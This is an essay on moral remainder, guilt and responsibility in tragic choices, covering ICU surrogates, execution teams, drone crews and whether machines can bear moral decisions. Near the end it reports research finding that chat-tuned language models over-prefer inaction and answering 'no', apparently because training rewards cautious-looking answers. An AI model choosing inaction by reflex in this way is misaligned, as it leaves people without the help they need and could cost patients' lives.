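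But this skips a step. She could save the first patient, and she could save the second instead, so the principle doesn't rule out either duty taken separately. The full argument shows that these five claims can't all be true:

1. She ought to save the first patient.
2. She ought to save the second patient.
3. She can't save both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
5. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

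The first, second and fourth claims together imply that she ought to save both patients. The fifth then implies that she can save both, which contradicts the third. Someone who denies that dilemmas exist gives up one of the first two claims. Williams gave up the fourth in "Ethical Consistency", and Tessman gives up the fifth.

Williams's solution seems to require giving up less. The physician can fulfill each duty on its own, and she has no duty to do the impossible. Accepting two duties while denying that they add up to one is less odd than it may sound, because people do something similar whenever they accidentally promise to be in two places at once. Both promises count, even though nobody thinks they have a duty to be in both places.

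Tessman can point out that someone who has lost all his money still owes what he borrowed, so an obligation can apparently survive the inability to meet it. But the debtor may have been careless with the money, while the physician did nothing to cause the shortage.

The physician may have decisive reasons to treat one patient while the other still has a claim on her. That remainder doesn't require a second verdict about what to do. A critic can reasonably object that a theory that gives two incompatible final verdicts doesn't help her decide, but the objection doesn't apply to a remainder.

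### Is there anything to feel guilty about?

Danaher explains that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that anything is left over. They accept that duties can conflict but think the physician can resolve most conflicts by comparing results, such as the years of healthy life she would save by treating each patient. Once she has worked out which patient to save, she has no remaining duty to the other. If she feels guilty about a justified choice, her guilt is a mistake, like fear of a harmless spider.

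Danaher, following Williams and Tessman, replies that in real conflicts people still feel the pull of the duty they didn't act on. A man who gives his money to a deworming charity, because it does more good per dollar, may keep thinking about the homeless people he could have helped. But this feeling can't settle whether the duty remains, because people also feel guilty when they never had a duty. Some plane crash survivors, for example, feel guilty that others died, though they had no duty to die too.

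Utilitarians can explain why good people feel guilty after making the right choice. R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, argued that it is useful to bring people up to hate killing and breaking promises, and that they can't turn off this hatred in the rare cases when one of those acts would be best. On this account, Jim has bad dreams only because he had a good upbringing.

One better reply to the consequentialists is that the physician can feel agent-regret without feeling guilty. She doesn't have to think she chose wrongly to be pained that she was the person who left the patient to die.

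Another view is that a remainder can be something a person owes, whether or not she feels anything. If a woman misses lunch with a friend because she stopped to rescue a drowning child, she should call him and explain. Critics say this is a new duty, which arises because he was left waiting, rather than what remains of her duty to meet him. The dispute may be impossible to settle, but she ought to call him either way.

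Neither reply defends guilt in the full sense, which requires having done something wrong. To defend that, one has to accept, with Walzer, that an act can be right overall and still wrong someone. This is easier to believe about torture than about a physician who treats one of two patients with an equal claim. Moving the ventilator is somewhere in between. The clinician takes away a machine that is keeping the first patient alive, without his agreement, which is more than failing to help him. It wouldn't be strange for her to think she had wronged him.

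### What the feeling shows about responsibility

Like the nurse with the mislabelled syringe, Larry feels guilty without deserving blame, while the pharmacist deserved blame but felt no guilt. So we can't tell whether people are to blame from whether they feel guilty.

The feeling can still be useful evidence, though. Someone with agent-regret thinks of the death as something he did, and he is often in a good position to know. The feeling may lead him to remember that he was driving a little too fast, or to notice that he owes someone an apology. But he still has to check what he controlled and what he knew, because people also reproach themselves for deaths they couldn't have prevented. And if he stops feeling bad about a death, that doesn't change what he controlled or knew when it happened.

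### Relatives who decide for a patient

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to make decisions, doctors usually ask a relative to make them. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 40 studies of people in this position, with 2,854 participants. Most of the decisions were about the end of life. In the studies that counted cases, at least a third of surrogates had suffered emotionally because of the decision, and the interview studies reported that many or most had. The effects were often substantial and usually lasted months, sometimes years.

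The most common complaints were stress, guilt about the decision and doubt about whether it was right. People often said that knowing what the patient would have wanted made deciding easier. Nine of the studies also found a few surrogates who benefited from deciding, for example by feeling satisfied that they had supported the patient.

Wendler and Rid warn that some studies couldn't separate the effect of deciding from grief, or from not knowing whether the patient would recover. Many researchers questioned people long after the event. In nine studies, fewer than half of the people contacted took part, and nine more didn't report a response rate. Of the 40 reports, 32 used American data, though relatives elsewhere can feel the same way. In *Decision-Making Processes in Surrogates of Cancer Patients*, a study of an intensive care unit in Taiwan, surrogates also blamed themselves, and they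 hesitated when a treatment would disfigure the patient.

A newer study gives a better idea of how many people are badly affected. Andersen, Butler and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, used data on 748 surrogates from five intensive care units in Pittsburgh. Six months after the patient's stay, an interviewer phoned and asked them five questions about their decisions on life support. The researchers turned the answers into a regret score from 0 to 100:

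| Regret after six months | Share of surrogates |
|---|---|
| None (0) | 27% |
| Mild (5 to 25) | 54% |
| Moderate to strong (30 to 100) | 19% |

So most of them had some regret, but usually not much. The median regret score was 15. It was 20 among those whose relative had died in hospital and 10 among the rest.

It is less clear whether people regretted the choice itself or the outcome. When Andersen and colleagues left the patient's later condition out of the analysis, surrogates who had agreed to limit life support scored 6.3 points higher on regret than others. When they included it, only death or severe disability made a significant difference, adding about 10 points. Among surrogates whose relative died in hospital, limiting life support was again associated with more regret, by about 10 points. But only 21 of those 267 patients had died without such a limit, so the comparison group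 was small.

Neither of the main analyses explained more than 6% of the variation in regret, so most of what makes one surrogate feel more regret than another remains unknown. The scale also doesn't measure grief, and a person can find a decision horrible to have made without regretting it.

Andersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people regret a choice more when they know less about what would have happened otherwise, because they can imagine many better outcomes. If that is right, the ventilator case is especially hard on the staff, who will never learn whether the first patient would have lived.

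### Parents in two countries

Everyone in the Pittsburgh study had taken part in the decisions. Finding out how much of the weight comes from deciding would require comparing them with people who lost a relative in the same way after someone else decided. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar tried to make this comparison with parents of newborn babies in *Tragic Choices* (2009).

In American neonatal intensive care units, doctors asked parents to decide whether to end life support. In France, doctors made the decision and assumed the parents' consent. Botti and colleagues analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit treatment. The researchers had contacted the parents two to three months after the death.

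The American parents often talked about guilt. One mother, whom the researchers call Sharon, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Another, Bridget, kept asking herself whether her son would still be alive if nobody had removed the ventilator. None of the French parents mentioned guilt, even indirectly. "I never blamed myself," said Nora, whose doctors had decided for her. She thought a specialist could judge better than a mother who knew nothing about newborn medicine.

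The French parents still wanted to know what the doctors were doing and why. Corinne was upset that nobody had involved her, although she approved of doctors not asking mothers to choose. Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in treatment decisions, while also wishing they hadn't had to make this one.

The interviews came from a larger project, in which Orfali and Gordon, in *Autonomy Gone Awry*, also found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better. This might have little to do with who decided. Botti and colleagues list several other differences between the countries:

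- French doctors gave parents less information about the alternatives, partly to protect them from uncertainty.
- American parents had to deal with medical teams that kept changing, so they may have had less emotional support.
- People in the two countries may differ in how far they trust doctors, and in how happy they are generally.
- American parents had less control than it seemed, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when a baby was already dying.

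The researchers could not separate these influences with 19 parents, so they ran experiments with students at Cornell University, whom they could assign to groups at random.

In the first, 177 students imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. If treatment continues, she has a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe brain damage, unable to speak or walk. If it stops, she will certainly die. Some students made the choice, and others read that the doctors had decided to stop. They then rated six negative emotions, such as distress and guilt, from 1 to 9. Botti and colleagues compared the students who chose to stop treatment with those whose doctors chose it:

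| Who decided to stop treatment | Average negative emotion |
|---|---|
| The student | 7.35 |
| The doctors, who explained both options | 6.61 |
| The doctors, who explained only their decision | 7.53 |

Having the doctors decide helped a little, but only if they explained the alternative. The students who chose felt worse, even though they were more confident that the decision was the best one. So doubt about the right answer can't fully explain the weight, although it was one of the most common complaints among real surrogates.

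In a second experiment, the doctors continued Julie's treatment instead. Students who chose for themselves again felt worse than those whose doctors decided (6.97 versus 6.25), whichever option they preferred.

Botti and colleagues think that people feel worse because they see themselves as the cause of the death. To test this, they ran a third experiment in which the doctors told some of the students that they saw no option but to withdraw treatment. This was supposed to make the choice feel less like the student's own, and the difference between choosing and not choosing disappeared. The doctors' statement lowered the average among students who chose from 7.42 to 6.81. But the difference also disappeared partly because the average among students who didn't choose was higher with the statement (6.89) than without it (6.40), which the theory doesn't explain.

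Participants in the experiments only imagined the baby, so their answers can't show how heavy a real choice is, and the groups differed by about one point or less on a nine-point scale. Still, the experiments make it more plausible that some of the contrast between the French and American parents came from who made the decision.

The comparison shows less about delegation, because the French parents never had a choice to hand over. Botti and colleagues point out that giving a choice to a doctor is itself a decision. A father who could have decided about his daughter's ventilator, but asked the doctors to decide, might still feel that he had let her die.

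The students didn't seem keen to delegate either, even though they hated making the choice. In the first experiment, those who had to choose rated how much they liked it at 1.60 out of 9, but when the researchers asked how much they would rather have had the doctors decide, the average was only 2.74.

In France the doctors had to decide, and interviews with parents can't show how deciding affected the doctors. The French system may have only moved the guilt from a mother who makes one such choice in her life to a doctor who makes many. Training and experience might make the choice easier for a doctor, or the guilt might build up with each case.

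### Execution teams

Executions differ from these medical cases because a court has already made the decision and the staff carry it out. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states: members of execution teams, support staff who comfort the families of the victim and the condemned prisoner, and guards with no part in executions. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, 246 people took part, and the researchers asked them in a questionnaire whether they agreed with 19 statements. One was that murderers have lost the right to live because of the nature of their crimes.

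The researchers were looking for moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts that would normally violate their standards. They may tell themselves that the act serves a good purpose, that the victim is less than human or that somebody else is responsible. The execution teams were the most ready to justify executions, deny personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners. The support staff rejected such thoughts, and the uninvolved guards did too, though less firmly.

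Prisons divide the work of an execution in a way that makes it easier to deny responsibility. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how each member of the team straps down one part of the prisoner's body, such as the left leg or the head. A guard at San Quentin who had strapped down prisoners' legs in 126 executions told an interviewer, "I wasn't the executioner." He was right in a narrow sense, and refusing would probably have saved nobody. Dividing the work let him describe his part in the killing differently, but he still knew what the straps were for and chose to fasten them.

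It is hard to tell whether the job produces these attitudes or attracts people who already have them. PsychiatryOnline reported that most of the 50 death-row staff Michael Osofsky had interviewed earlier worked there by choice. But Bandura writes that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which suggests that the work has an effect.

The questionnaire measured how people think about executions, not how much they suffer. Some of the men told the researchers that they felt no pain or sorrow. One of them was disturbed by how little he felt, and said, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." The first execution had upset him, but the next two or three hadn't.

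Other staff have been far worse off. The journalist Chiara Eisner interviewed people involved in executions across 17 states, including executioners, guards, lawyers and a nurse. Most reported serious mental and physical effects, and only one had received any psychological support from the government. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties* reports that in South Carolina, a former executioner killed himself, and two members of an execution team sued the prison service for pressuring them to take part. The men also complained that they had no mental health support, and both are now classed as permanently disabled by depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

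These reports don't contradict the questionnaire. People who can put the killing out of their minds may stay on the team, while those who can't may leave, and a journalist is more likely to hear from somebody who wants to talk about the damage. Nobody knows what share of executioners belongs to each group. Chiappetta and Johnson explain in *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars* that there is little research because getting access to the teams is difficult.

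### Drone crews

Clinicians who treat soldiers use the term moral injury for the lasting harm that people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, used it mainly for soldiers whose commanders had betrayed them. In 2009, the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues gave it this broader meaning, which includes harm from a soldier's own actions. Moral injury can occur with PTSD, but its typical emotions are guilt and shame, while PTSD often begins with fear.

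Drone crews make a useful comparison because they kill without being in physical danger, so if a strike distresses them, fear for their own lives can't be the cause. They may also see more of the person they kill than a bomber pilot does. A crew can watch a man for days, sometimes with his children around him, and then watch what people do with his body.

The available figures don't suggest that drone crews suffer more than other troops. In 2014, Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues reported that 4.3% of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in a survey had a pattern of symptoms that matched PTSD. They compared this with rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and previous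 deployments.

Both results have limits. Pilots have a reason to hide symptoms from military doctors, who can ground them. Drone crews often blame long hours and changing shifts for their stress, so their distress doesn't always come from killing. The standard military checklist for PTSD at the time covered nightmares, avoidance and jumpiness but not guilt or shame, so a crew member could score low and still be deeply ashamed of a strike.

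## Can a machine bear the weight of such a choice?

When a doctor passes a choice to a colleague, the colleague can take on the burden. He may lie awake over it, he is responsible for what he decides, and the family can ask him to explain. Sparrow argues that a machine could never take over a moral decision in this way, however capable it became. His critics think his standard for responsibility is too strict.

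### A mortgage, a car and a father

Sparrow compares Adam, who let an app decide whether doctors should keep his father alive, with two other men who need advice. Brian struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app to work out what a mortgage will cost him. Charles's car is making a funny noise, and he does what an engineer at a reliable garage suggests. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow for not thinking harder, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves they acted sensibly. Sparrow thinks Adam can't console himself this way, even if his app was the best available.

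His explanation comes from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Brian's sum has the same answer whoever does it, so it makes no difference who does. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Sparrow's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral questions have better and worse answers. Otherwise Adam would have nothing to be torn about.
2. Even so, a moral dilemma is always a dilemma for somebody in particular.
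3. If that person chooses badly, any remorse will be about his own decision, whoever advised him.
4. So a machine can make a moral decision of its own only if it makes sense to suppose that it might feel remorse.
5. It makes no sense to suppose this of a machine.

In the second step, Sparrow argues that the way someone thinks about a moral question is part of how well he answers it. This doesn't mean that Adam's choice is right just because he approves of it. Brian's sum is still correct if he does it in a spiteful mood, but if Adam lets his father die out of spite, the spite is part of what he did wrong, even if an ethics panel would have recommended the same thing.

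Sparrow argues that Charles's decision about his car has both a technical and a moral side, since bad brakes can kill someone. The engineer can diagnose the brakes for Charles, but Charles has to answer for driving the car. The ventilator case divides in the same way. A machine could estimate that one patient has a 20% chance of survival and the other 70%, which would be like diagnosing the brakes. Whether to take the ventilator from the first patient is a moral question, like whether Charles should drive.

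But people do hand moral decisions to each other. The French doctors who ended life support for newborn babies made those decisions themselves and were responsible for them. If Adam asked his father's doctors to choose, he would be responsible for asking, and they would be responsible for the choice. So the first three steps show only that a moral decision needs an owner, and the case against machines depends on the last two.

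### Why remorse might need a face

To defend the fifth step, Sparrow asks what it would take for a machine to feel remorse. Guilt can ruin a person's life, and forgiveness can change it. People can pity a man because he has become a wrongdoer. They tell remorse from similar states, such as annoyance at getting caught, largely by a person's face and voice. Sparrow doesn't see what could make it true that a machine that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. Whatever it printed, people could still doubt whether the words matched anything inside, and he thinks this doubt leaves the word "remorse" with no use.

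Sparrow's appeal to the face is the weakest part of his argument. A man who is completely paralysed can feel remorse that nobody sees, and people believe in the remorse of letter writers they have never met. Sparrow could reply that we already know what sort of creature wrote the letter. That is a good reply, but it means that the sort of creature is what matters, and the face is only the usual evidence of it.

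Sparrow had defended a similar view in an earlier paper, *The Turing triage test*, about when a machine would count as a person. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a machine can think if it can fill a person's place in a conversation. Sparrow proposed putting the machine in a person's place in a triage dilemma instead. Suppose a hospital has only enough emergency power to run either a patient's ventilator or an intelligent computer that will be lost for ever if it stops. The computer passes the test if it could sometimes be reasonable to save it and let the patient die.

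If being a person only requires certain mental abilities, future computers will probably qualify. Sparrow finds this so hard to accept that he treats it as a refutation of that view. *The Turing triage test* sets out an alternative, on which being a person is bound up with other people's remorse, grief and sympathy, and a machine can't be the object of these feelings until its face and body are about as expressive as a human's. But someone who thinks mental abilities are enough can accept that the computer might deserve to be saved, so the test makes their view uncomfortable to hold without refuting it.

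In the triage test the machine is the possible victim, and in Adam's case it is the possible decision-maker. Sparrow thinks it fails in both roles because nobody can wrong it or forgive it.

### Who vouches for the 70%?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the same problem arises when a machine only gives advice. They start from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defending it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave doesn't really know what she is claiming. A parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red isn't claiming anything, even if it is always right.

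If machines can't be responsible for their acts, they can't be responsible for their assertions either. So when a triage program displays "70%", it hasn't testified that the new arrival has a 70% chance. Somebody such as the manufacturer, a regulator or a doctor who has watched the program for years has to vouch for the number. Sparrow and Flenady call the difficulty of finding such a person the testimony gap. They think it often goes unnoticed because somebody has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

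Their claim is narrower than it sounds. They accept that people can learn from a reliable parrot, as they can from a thermometer. They also don't require anyone vouching for the program to explain how it works, since a good record may be enough. But the hospital can't make a doctor able to vouch for the program just by declaring that she does. If it makes the clinician at the bedside answerable for a number she can't check, it treats her unfairly and the number is no better supported.

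The same applies in war. Sparrow and Flenady point out that a machine that only lists targets is no less troubling than one that fires, if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list.

### An adviser that can predict Adam

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story about Adam's father to bring out the opposite reaction. An AI called Hal has now accompanied Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant, so he looks for someone who knows him well enough to help and finds that Hal is the best candidate. Gogoshin expects few people would blame Adam for consulting it.

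That seems right, and Gogoshin agrees with Sparrow that Adam stays responsible for what happens. But Hal is good at predicting what Adam would do, which may not be what he should do. If Adam has avoided hospitals and hard conversations all his life, an accurate prediction will reflect that. The patient is also Adam's father, Zack. Sparrow makes Zack a moral philosopher who argued throughout his career for doing whatever is best for the greatest number, but often put his own family first. A machine that had spent years with Zack would be more useful than Hal, but Zack's arguments and his conduct might still lead it to different answers.

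Sparrow also claims that moral advice gets its weight from the adviser's life. Someone who has ended a parent's life support can tell Adam things that would be banal if printed on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that a person might read advice on a tea towel, know nothing about who printed it, and still decide that the advice was right. Both claims can be true. A good reason is good wherever it comes from, but people have to choose which reasons to take seriously, and an adviser's life helps them choose.

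Gogoshin's other, more damaging objection is that most people who act badly already know better, and fail because they are weak, impulsive, selfish or inattentive. Remorse helps because people dread it beforehand and change their behaviour after feeling it. That is how it works in humans, but something else might make a machine notice what matters morally and act on it, in which case the machine might not need remorse.

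### A variable called guilt

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed software that uses a number representing guilt to change what an armed robot does. It has only run in simulations. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes the software, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) explains how it works.

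A separate program, the ethical governor, checks each attack beforehand against rules drawn from the laws of war, and estimates the damage to civilians. After the attack, the robot compares this estimate with the damage it observes or that troops on the ground report. If the real damage is worse than expected by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the robot's guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also add to it. The formula is:

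guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the result was, θ is a threshold that the commander or designer sets for each robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person will feel guilty in a given situation.

In the worked example, a robot helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun bombs an enemy unit. It expects no harm to civilians, but two die and a building is badly damaged. To get β, the adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight:

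| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the 1 stands for a misjudgement of one level, not for one death or one building. The threshold makes no difference in this example, and the mission has medium importance, so a is 0.75. The robot's guilt rises by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75.

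Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, with lower limits for more destructive weapons. The robot loses its bombs at a guilt level of 57.75. It then attacks a second target with a missile, more civilians die unexpectedly, and its guilt reaches the maximum of 100. It can no longer fire, but it can still scout. The guilt level never goes down during a mission. An operator can override the lock, but must explicitly take responsibility and accept an outside review.

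Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily and say nobody should use them in a real weapon. They also deny that the robot feels guilty. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin says the aim is to make harmful events less likely to happen again. He hopes to extend the method to compassion and remorse in robots that look after children and the elderly.

The adaptor does reproduce one effect of guilt, greater caution after doing harm. It might even do this more reliably than guilt, since soldiers can talk themselves out of guilt and the execution teams in the prison studies seem to have done so. But penalty points on a driving licence do the same, and nobody thinks they are guilt. They add up, and at some total the driver has to stop driving, whether or not he is sorry.

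Smits and De Boeck's model also includes parts of guilt that the adaptor leaves out, such as thinking badly of oneself, worrying about the act and wanting to make amends. The robot doesn't go back to the damaged building or owe anything to the people who lived there. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could turn the robot's mistakes into new rules. That would be closer to learning from guilt, but they hadn't built it.

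The formula also responds to the wrong thing for a tragic choice, because it adds guilt when the damage was worse than the robot expected. If the robot had correctly predicted both deaths, and its rules had allowed the attack, its own assessment would have added nothing. But a person feels the weight exactly when the death is foreseen, as when a clinician moves a ventilator knowing that the first patient will die. If the mission had been highly important, with a at 0.5, the same two deaths would have added only 38.5. The families of the dead would have lost just as much, even if a person might reasonably think the attack was more justified.

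### Moral zombies

A more elaborate program could fix some of these faults by counting the deaths it expected, arranging compensation and apologising. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that it still wouldn't be a moral agent, meaning something that can be responsible for what it does.

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises like anyone else, but feels no shame or sympathy. She thinks it can't be a moral agent because it can't understand what it does to people. In her view, you have to have felt pain to know what it means to hurt someone. It needn't be the same pain, so a man who has felt some other pain can understand a woman in labour.

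Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the person's aching arms aren't the robot's reason for helping, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them. It is following an instruction. She argues that instructions are only proxies for what matters. A robot told never to make people cry won't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but no list of exceptions will cover every case.

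On her view, the weights in Arkin's table can't be values, however carefully someone chooses them, because "entities that do not feel cannot value".

The pharmacist who skipped the final check on a syringe felt nothing, but he was still to blame for the death. This is consistent with Véliz's view, because she requires only a capacity for feeling, which he had. Psychopaths are a harder case for her, because they seem to lack guilt and sympathy. She uses them as evidence that intelligence doesn't produce morality. But they do feel pain and pleasure, so by her own account, feeling pain and pleasure isn't enough for moral understanding. Courts also usually convict psychopaths who kill, which suggests that many people don't think a murderer has to be capable of guilt to be responsible.

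Her description of machines is also out of date. In 2021, she wrote that nobody could persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, and that a killer robot couldn't turn pacifist. Language models now often change their answers when a user gives them an argument, and they refuse some tasks. They may do so without understanding anything, as her zombies would, but she can no longer cite a difference in outward behavior. Her argument now rests on the claim that something without experience can't grasp why pain matters, which is plausible but unproven.

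Véliz's zombie is also a problem for Sparrow. It has a human face and cries convincingly, so it would pass any test based on expression, but by definition it feels nothing. Sparrow must either say that it doesn't feel remorse, which means expression isn't enough, or say that it does, which means he is using the word differently from Véliz and most people.

### Does any machine feel anything?

Both philosophers assume that today's machines have no feelings. Véliz admits that she can't prove this, but points out that she can't prove it about rocks either, and thinks that anyone who claims that algorithms feel has to give evidence. She suspects that feeling may need a living body, because a racing heart and sweating skin are part of fear. Other philosophers think that anything with the right organisation would feel, whatever it was made of, but no test settles who is right.

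A language model's own words are poor evidence of whether it has feelings. If a user tells one that its advice killed somebody, it may well reply that it is deeply sorry. But its developers trained it on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of apologies, and then trained it further to give answers that people like, so it would probably apologize whether or not it felt anything. A reply that it is only a program and has no feelings would also be weak evidence, since developers can train a model to say that too.

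### Fining a company and correcting a machine

Some philosophers think a machine could be responsible in a limited way without feeling anything. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) draws on theories that start with how people hold each other responsible. On one such theory, being responsible depends on these practices, whereas the usual view is that people should hold someone responsible only if he already is.

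Tigard argues that some of these practices could work on machines. People might sanction a system that caused harm so that it behaves differently afterwards. He notes that governments already fine companies, though a company can't respond the way people want a wrongdoer to. He accepts that this falls short of the full responsibility of a human being, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a machine with greater general intelligence than people have.

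Sanctions on a machine could be useful. If a triage program keeps taking ventilators from patients who would have lived, correcting it may save the next patient. But carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes for the same reason, and nobody holds the brakes responsible. Correcting the program would give nothing to a family that wants someone to understand what happened to their father.

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also compares AI systems with companies, which many philosophers think can be responsible for things that no single employee decided. He tentatively argues that an AI system might be responsible in a similar way if it met certain conditions. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers the liability, or both. He treats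 consciousness as a separate matter. It might give a machine a stronger moral status, but he calls it "very hypothetical".

The comparison has a weak point, because a company has directors who can be ashamed of what it did and visit the bereaved, and it pays fines with its own money. An AI system has neither directors nor savings, so a person or a company pays under a liability transfer. That may be a good arrangement, but the machine isn't carrying the burden. Sparrow had already objected in his 2007 paper on autonomous weapons that nobody can properly punish something that doesn't suffer.

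### Do language models choose differently from people?

If feelings guide people's choices, a machine without them might choose differently. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave language models of the GPT-4 generation a set of dilemmas and compared the models' answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some of the dilemmas, like the trolley cases, required a choice between the best overall result and a moral rule.

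Both people and the models preferred doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias, but the models' preference was stronger. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed when the researchers reworded the question. A model with this habit might answer "no" both when a doctor asks whether to take a patient off a ventilator and when she asks whether to leave him on it. Both results appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

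A bias towards inaction could cause avoidable deaths in triage, because the program's recommendations would depend more on what happens if nobody acts than on the patients. In the ventilator case, it would tend to leave the ventilator with the patient who has a 20% chance. If the ventilator had a timer that stopped it unless someone renewed the cycle, the program would tend to let him die.

The models were less willing to act than people, which suggests that a lack of feeling is not why they choose differently. In experiments by Cushman and colleagues, people reacted physically against performing a violent act even when they knew it was harmless. If that kind of aversion is part of why people prefer not to act, a chooser without it should be more willing to act than people are.

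Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of a model with and without the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. Hardly anyone thinks a model has feelings before this training and loses them afterwards, so a lack of feeling can't explain why the two versions differ. A simpler explanation is that developers reward cautious answers, and "no" and "do nothing" often look cautious.

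People and language models differ in many other ways, including what they have learned and how they read a question. To find out how feeling affects these choices, researchers would need two decision-makers that differed only in whether they felt anything, and nobody knows how to build or recognise such a pair. The models in this study are several generations old, and since the biases seem to come from training, newer models may not share them.

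## Do people feel less responsible when a machine takes part in the decision?

Working with a machine can change how a person feels about a death, even if the machine feels nothing and can't share the burden. A doctor who uses a triage program, for example, might feel that the choice was partly the program's. Psychologists have tested this mostly with computer games, simulated drones and small sums of money. They usually ask whether people feel less in control or less responsible, not whether they feel less dread or guilt.

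### Two ways to measure the feeling

Much of this research is about the sense of agency, the experience of causing something by one's own action. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) distinguishes this experience from who actually did what, and from people's judgements about who did what. People sometimes feel that they caused something they didn't, or don't feel responsible for something they did cause.

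The simplest way to measure the feeling is to ask people how much control they had over an outcome, or whether they were responsible for it. But people may give the answer that makes them look good. Haggard also points out that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it.

The other method uses an illusion about time. Participants in the classic experiment watched a hand go round a clock face and pressed a key, and a tone followed a quarter of a second later. They then judged where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They placed the press slightly later than when it caused no tone, and the tone slightly earlier than when it came without a press. The two events seemed closer together than they were, an effect called temporal binding. It didn't occur when the movements were involuntary, so researchers take a shorter judged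 interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

People can't easily bias this measure in their own favour, because they don't know what a short interval is supposed to mean. But researchers disagree about what it means. As Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) explain in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, some experiments have found binding between a cause and its effect when nobody acted intentionally. Another found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements. Binding might therefore show only that the brain has connected a cause with an effect. Defenders of the measure reply that researchers can allow for this by comparing each result with a well-matched condition in which the participant doesn't act.

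Ratings and binding can differ because they seem to draw on different information. Someone who rates her control can consider everything she knows about the situation, including who else could have acted. Judging a short interval probably depends more on a quick, automatic link between a movement and its effect. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) found that the two measures gave different results in a task where actions only sometimes produced an outcome. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) found that removing a short break from their task reversed an effect on people's ratings but not the effect on binding.

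### A partner called Bobby

Le and colleagues used both measures in an online game. A circle grew on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost points in every round. They lost fewer if they waited longer, but the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. They played some rounds alone and others with an artificial partner called Bobby, a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was really a simple program that stopped the circle in at most 30% of rounds.

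The first experiment had 123 participants in the final analysis. The second had 102, and added rounds in which Bobby watched but couldn't act.

| Condition | Rated control out of 100 (first, second experiment) | Judged interval as a share of the real one (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7, 71.6 | 0.98, 0.89 |
| Bobby only watches | not tested, 69.7 | not tested, 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5, 62.0 | 0.91, 0.84 |

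People felt less in control when Bobby could act. The researchers counted only the rounds in which participants stopped the circle themselves, so people were rating the same action with the same effect. Bobby's presence made no clear difference when it could only watch, so the ratings apparently fell because Bobby might act.

The judged intervals, however, were shorter when Bobby could act, which would mean a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues suggest this happened because people chose to act when they could have left it to Bobby, or because the brain was working harder to tell their actions from Bobby's. But the evidence for this difference is weak. In the first experiment, the data were only 2.3 times as likely if Bobby affected the intervals as if it didn't, and adding the second experiment raised this ratio to about 3.

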